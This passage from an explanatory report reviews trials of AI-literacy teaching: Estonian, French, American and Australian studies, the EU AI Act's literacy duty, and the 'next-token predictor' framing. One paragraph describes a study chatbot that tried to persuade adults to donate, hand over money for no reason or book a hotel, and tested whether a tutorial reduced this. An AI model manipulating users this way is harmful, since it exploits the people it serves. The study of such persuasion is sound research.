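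No survey seems to have measured how many ordinary users open these documents, and no experiment seems to have tested whether reading them changes what people know, whom they trust or which answers they accept. Probably few people read them, since only two of ten students opened a short set of questions and answers inside the chat window. The documents can still reach the public indirectly, when a journalist reports that a model did badly on a test or broke one of its company's rules.

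### Lessons and campaigns

A lesson can explain more than a label, but only to people who attend. It also comes hours or months before they have to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. Four recent trials compared people who had been taught about chatbots with people who had not.

| Trial | Teaching | Knowledge | Trust | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 Estonian pupils | A text that took about four minutes to read | Higher, self-rated | Not reported | Rejected more right answers |
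| 116 French pupils | A two-hour workshop | Little change, self-rated | Little change | Questioned poor replies more often |
| 274 American adults | An interactive tutorial | Higher, self-rated | Fell as much as in the comparison group | Gave in to persuasion less often |
| 592 Australian adults | A short animation or a set of images | Higher | Lower | Only intentions measured |

The Estonian trial is the most direct test of whether explaining word prediction helps. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned pupils aged 18 or 19 to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its weaknesses and gave tips for using it. The pupils then solved eight mathematics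 puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

Pupils who had read the longer text followed 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19% in the other group, so they had become more suspicious but no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. With only 36 pupils, the trial could have missed a useful reduction in errors, and it needs repeating with a much larger group.

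In the French workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a question would produce a good answer, judging the reply and asking again. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in, and half of these questions left out important information.

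Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% for those who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether a reply was correct, though their final marks were only slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

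In the American trial, described in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one group of adults did a tutorial in which they acted as a language model in training. They predicted missing words, imitated example answers and chose the replies that people would prefer. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower in the tutorial group, after adjusting for differences such as education and trust in AI.

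Learning how models work may not be what protected the tutorial group. The tutorial also gave examples of manipulation and showed how a model can use emotional appeals, and those parts alone might have been enough. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a general loss of trust doesn't explain the difference. Resisting persuasion also isn't always good judgement, since the tutorial group was less likely to give to a real children's charity.

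The Australian trial came closest to teaching people when to use a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, recruited adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Participants rated how likely they were to ask it higher-risk health questions. The average was 2.4 out of 5 among those who had seen the animation, 2.7 among those who had seen the images, and 3.1 among those who had seen neither. The teaching made no difference to how likely they were to ask lower-risk questions. Someone who follows this pattern might still ask ChatGPT what ferritin is but call the clinic about her own result. However, the trial measured only intentions, and people may not keep to them when they are worried.

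Most evidence on training for educators comes from self-ratings, knowledge tests or interviews, according to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*. They instead studied more than 17,000 messages over 18 months, from chatbots that 87 educators had built during an online course. The way the educators tested their chatbots didn't match the way people later used them. Even people who know a system's limits may have trouble predicting what others will type.

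A public campaign could reach far more people than a course, but probably for only a minute or two each. The Australian animation is the closest thing to a trial of such a campaign, but its viewers were study participants, and a real campaign would also have to get people's attention.

European law concentrates on workplaces. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. This duty took effect on 2 February 2025. That November, the European Commission's draft digital omnibus proposed replacing it with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage training for these people. Both versions cover a receptionist who runs a clinic's chatbot but not a patient who uses it.

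### Does "it predicts the next word" mislead people?

A short explanation can replace one mistake with another. Someone who learns only that a chatbot predicts words may conclude that it can't do mathematics or follow an argument, although current chatbots solve problems that most people can't. The same person may also think it never looks anything up, which is partly why Lin objects to the phrase "just a next-token predictor".

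The Estonian result fits this objection, since pupils who read about word prediction rejected correct mathematics more often. But their text also listed ChatGPT's weaknesses, so the explanation of word prediction may not have been the cause.

The sentence is true and useful but incomplete. Unlike the idea that a chatbot looks up answers in a database, it explains why the same question can get two different answers and why a false reply can sound as confident as a true one. It also stays true for longer than a list of things chatbots can't do, which may be out of date within months. But it gives no guidance on which answers to doubt. A better version might say that a chatbot composes its answers from patterns in the text it was trained on, sometimes after searching the web, and that it is more reliable on widely documented facts than on rare or local ones. A trial could compare the two versions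 by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept after reading each.

### Does knowing more change what people do?

People often know about a problem but carry on as before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering false answers had not changed their trust in language models. One participant had become a bit suspicious but said, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Two of the Americans CNTI interviewed worried that their full history of questions could identify them, but their only precaution was to leave out particular details.

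Knowing more about AI might even make people overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people using ChatGPT in a study generally overestimated how well they had done. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate did so the most.

These findings are weaker evidence against teaching than they appear. The Aalto result is about people who thought they knew a lot, and in the French trial pupils' ratings of themselves didn't predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. Unchanged trust also isn't always a failure, because someone who already expected one answer in ten to be wrong has no reason to change how much she trusts the chatbot when she finds a wrong answer.

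The French and American trials also show that teaching can change behaviour, at least for a short time. In both, people used what they learned, while the Estonian pupils only read. That may be why the results differed, though the trials also differed in length, age group and what they measured. The reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, taught people nothing about language models, but it came just as they were deciding whether to change their answer.
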